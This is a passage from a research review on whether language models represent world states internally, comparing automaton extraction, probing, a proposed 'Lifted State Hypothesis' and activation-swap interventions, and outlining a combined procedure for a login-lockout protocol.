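| Object removed, then put into another box | 62 | 24 | 1 | 50 |

The larger model rarely fails on the last kind of text, so it must somehow take account of order or of the specific box. Tang and colleagues also found signs of a box-specific mechanism, but it was too weak to override the mark. An automaton extracted from answers to the original texts could have removed objects only from the named box and still had high fidelity. The new texts would have provided counterexamples.

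The failed probes are again weak evidence on their own, but the interventions and the correctly predicted failures make the case much stronger. However, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of non-empty boxes in less than 30 per cent of cases in the setting that Tang and colleagues probed. They limited the layer analysis to cases that the model got right, and the probe results for Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern, but a model trained to track boxes reliably might work differently.

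### What could count as a state

A model that assembles its answers from facts scattered over the text may not have one activation for each state of the world. In July 2026, Park and Choi proposed a looser definition, which they call the Lifted State Hypothesis. Under this definition, two inputs belong to the same type if the model behaves the same way on both in every context within a chosen range, as measured by a computation the researcher selects. The Myhill-Nerode equivalence is the special case in which the computation is whether a string is accepted and the range includes every continuation.

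They then suppose that the model reuses one internal component for all inputs of a type. Each component $k$ has a filter $z_k$, which determines how strongly an input $e$ activates it, and a value $\phi_k$, which it contributes to the activation:

$$h(e) = \sum_k \sigma(z_k^{\top} q(e))\,\phi_k + r(e)$$

Here $q(e)$ is the model's representation of the input, $\sigma$ converts the match with the filter into a strength, and $r(e)$ is everything the components leave out. A component that serves a whole type in this way is called a lifted state. It may be graded and may overlap with other lifted states.

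The hypothesis predicts that exceptions will be hard to learn. If two inputs activate the same component about equally, changing that component's value shifts its contribution to both. Park and Choi tested this on seven Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They first taught the models to label multiples of 2 and 5 positive and multiples of 3 negative, but held back the multiples of 4. The models mostly labeled these positive too. When Park and Choi then trained the models further to label multiples of 4 negative, accuracy fell on the other even numbers, although the training data still included them with their original positive label. Accuracy fell less on multiples of 5.

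This fits the hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. Park and Choi left out numbers that belong to more than one group, so their multiples of 5 all end in 5, while their multiples of 4 end in an even digit, like the other even numbers. Any learner that generalises from similar digits would confuse the even numbers with each other more than with the multiples of 5, whether or not it has reusable states. The equation is also hard to refute, because $r(e)$ can absorb whatever doesn't fit.

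The hypothesis also does not describe how one lifted state leads to the next, as an automaton must. If the range of contexts is too small, a type may not even have a definite next type. For example, suppose an account locks after three wrong passwords, and we judge it only by whether it is open now. Having no wrong passwords and having two then belong to the same type, but one more wrong password leaves the first account open and locks the second. Types behave like states only if the range is closed under adding symbols, which means that putting any symbol in front of a continuation in the range gives another continuation in the range.

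A deterministic automaton is the wrong target for some tasks. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* that a model reading code often can't see which transition occurred. If a program swaps two variables depending on a random number, the model can only assign each order a probability of one half until the program prints a value. The model then has to track a belief, meaning a probability distribution over states, and an extraction method that assigns a single next state would misdescribe even a model that does this perfectly.

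### Combining the methods

Extraction and probing can each supply what the other lacks. Extraction can propose states that nobody has named, and a probe can look for them in a model too large for a full automaton. Interventions can then test whether the model uses them. For the login protocol, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Choose a few types of event and one output, preferably an action. Extract an automaton from the model's responses to one set of sessions, and measure its fidelity on longer sessions.
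2. Run the extracted automaton on fresh sessions to label every position. Train probes on some of these sessions and test them on the rest, with an untrained model, a predictor that sees recent events in order, and labels shuffled among positions with equal gaps as controls. Check whether the decoded states follow the automaton's transitions.
3. Swap the activations that supposedly carry the state between sessions, feed in several more events, and compare the outputs with the automaton's predictions. Include swaps between sessions in the same state, which should change nothing.

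The labels in step 2 come from the automaton extracted from the model, not from the protocol's rules. This matters when the model gets the rules wrong. If Qwen2.5-1.5B treated two failures as a lock, a probe trained on the official states would fail to separate the two-failure state from the locked state, and the reason would be unclear. The extracted automaton would merge those two states, so a probe trained on its states could still succeed.

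The automaton should come from the model's outputs where possible. If it comes from clusters of activations, a probe on those same activations is almost guaranteed to succeed because the clusters define the states, and only the transitions and the swaps provide independent evidence. If the automaton predicts the outputs but no probe finds its states before the question, the model may be computing them only when the question arrives, as Tang and colleagues' models seem to do. The swap should then be made at the positions from which the model retrieves the facts it needs.

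Markovian Circuit Tracing, by Abdullah X, came closest to the full procedure and includes other controls that would be useful here. Clustering the last four symbols instead of the activations gave a transition error of 1.032 in the easy condition, compared with 0.114 for the trained models, so grouping recent inputs did not reproduce the result. The controls for the interventions include an average activation and a random activation of matching size. But the models were tiny, and Abdullah X says that recovering named states without labels is outside the benchmark's scope.

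Researchers have tried the parts of this approach separately on pretrained language models. Carrasco and colleagues extracted automata from GPT-2's outputs. The work on GPT-OSS-20B described earlier clustered activations into a state machine and named its states. Tang and colleagues combined probes with interventions, but took their candidate variables from the task's design. Mouseli and Moayedi swapped states in the text by giving an agent reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock value. The agent acted on that reasoning even when its own history contradicted it.

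No published study appears to have extracted states from a pretrained language model, located them with controlled probes on fresh data, and then used swaps to test them against the extracted transitions. The login protocol would be a reasonable place to start, because its automaton is small and its true states can be used to check the result afterwards.
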